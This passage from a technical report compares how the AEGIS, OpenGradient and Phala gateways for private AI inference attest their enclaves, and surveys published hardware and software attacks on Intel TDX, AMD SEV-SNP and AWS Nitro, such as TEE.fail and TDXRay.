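OpenGradient separates a customer's identity from the content of their requests. The client encrypts each request with the enclave's public key and sends it through a separate relay. That relay sees the customer's network address but can't read the prompt, while the enclave reads the prompt but doesn't see the address. If the operators of the relay and the enclave share their records, they can connect customers with prompts.

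The client gets the enclave's key from a public registry on a blockchain. The registry checks the attestation when it admits an enclave, so by default the client relies on that earlier check and on whoever approves measurements for the registry. Customers who use OpenGradient's local proxy can require a particular measurement, which is closer to AEGIS's approach. The enclave also signs every response, and the client software rejects any without a valid signature.

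Phala's gateway runs on Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), which protects a whole virtual machine. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a client library that checks the gateway's attestation before sending anything. On the same page, Phala also invites developers to keep their existing OpenAI software and change only the address, but Phala's *Trust Boundary* warns that ordinary clients don't check the attestation. Developers who change only the address get an encrypted connection to the gateway but no proof of what is running there.

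Phala forwards requests only to AI services that also run in protected hardware, and refuses if it can't verify the next server. This avoids sending plaintext to an ordinary provider, but customers can't use Phala to reach models that run only on unprotected servers. The evidence of protection covers the machine running the model for some services, but only a router in front of it for others.

| | AEGIS | OpenGradient | Phala |
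|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | AWS Nitro | AWS Nitro | Intel TDX |
| Who checks the gateway before content leaves the client | The user's verifier | The registry, when it admits the enclave | The client, if it uses Phala's verification software |
| Where the gateway sends requests | Three approved services | Ordinary providers | Services in protected hardware |

Xie and colleagues write that existing attested gateways let clients verify them only after sending content. The two companies' current documentation describes earlier checks, so timing no longer clearly distinguishes AEGIS from their gateways. AEGIS still has much less code to audit than OpenGradient's gateway, and its verifier always checks the running enclave itself.

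Both companies' descriptions come from their own documentation, and outside checks of Phala's systems have had mixed results. zkSecurity (2025) audited dstack, the software Phala uses to run programs in protected machines, and Phala addressed the findings. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of the AI service Venice, which sends encrypted prompts through a gateway that Phala operates. The attestations were valid as far as the router behind the gateway, but the gateway was running a development version of dstack. Customers therefore need to check which version an operator has deployed, even if auditors have approved the software. Phala tells customers to get their list of reviewed releases from an independent source, because the source labels in its attestation reports are not proof.

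### Attacks on the enclave hardware

All of these designs fail if an attacker can forge an attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this on Intel TDX in *TEE.fail*, using a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its main board. TDX encrypts the same data in the same way each time, so patterns in the encrypted memory revealed the key behind the machine's attestations. With that key, the researchers could sign a valid attestation for a program running with no protection.

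They broke the guarantees for every application that relied on dstack. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. A verifier like AEGIS's would not detect a forged TDX attestation, because the forgery could contain the expected measurement, nonce and certificate.

The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system, and a relay operator with its own servers has both. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's comparable technology, SEV-SNP, is also vulnerable, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, for the same reason. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that people use enclaves precisely to protect against someone with physical access.

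Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers check where the machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel says owners can use certificates presented during attestation to show which machines they control. With either method, customers have to trust whoever guards the building.

Other attacks need only software. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from virtual machines protected by TDX by watching which parts of memory the machines used while converting text into tokens, without decrypting anything. All three generations of Intel server processor they tested were affected. This leak is a greater danger to services that run models than to AEGIS, which takes its token counts from the provider's response and doesn't tokenise prompts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on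 AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the processors derive their attestation keys.

These attacks did not target AWS Nitro, where AEGIS ran. A relay operator who rents a Nitro machine can't attach a device to it, because the machine is in Amazon's data centre. The customer has to trust Amazon instead, including its hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from one another. Trail of Bits also warns that an enclave may share part of the processor's cache with the operator's virtual machine. It is unclear whether an operator could use this to extract data from the enclave.

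AWS Nitro did better than Google Cloud in one recent test. VUSec, a security research group, combined two processor flaws known since 2018 and stole a web server's encryption key from another customer's machine on Google Cloud. On AWS, the same attack leaked some non-sensitive data from the host but nothing from other customers, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025). AWS sponsored part of the research.

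Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a more recent safeguard on AWS's newest machines, a mathematical proof that the part of the hypervisor separating virtual machines keeps their data private. The proof assumes correct hardware and a correct compiler, and so far it covers the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. It applies only to machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, whereas Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS on an older Intel one. To benefit from the proof, an operator would have to move the relay to the newer machines and publish a new measurement for clients to check.
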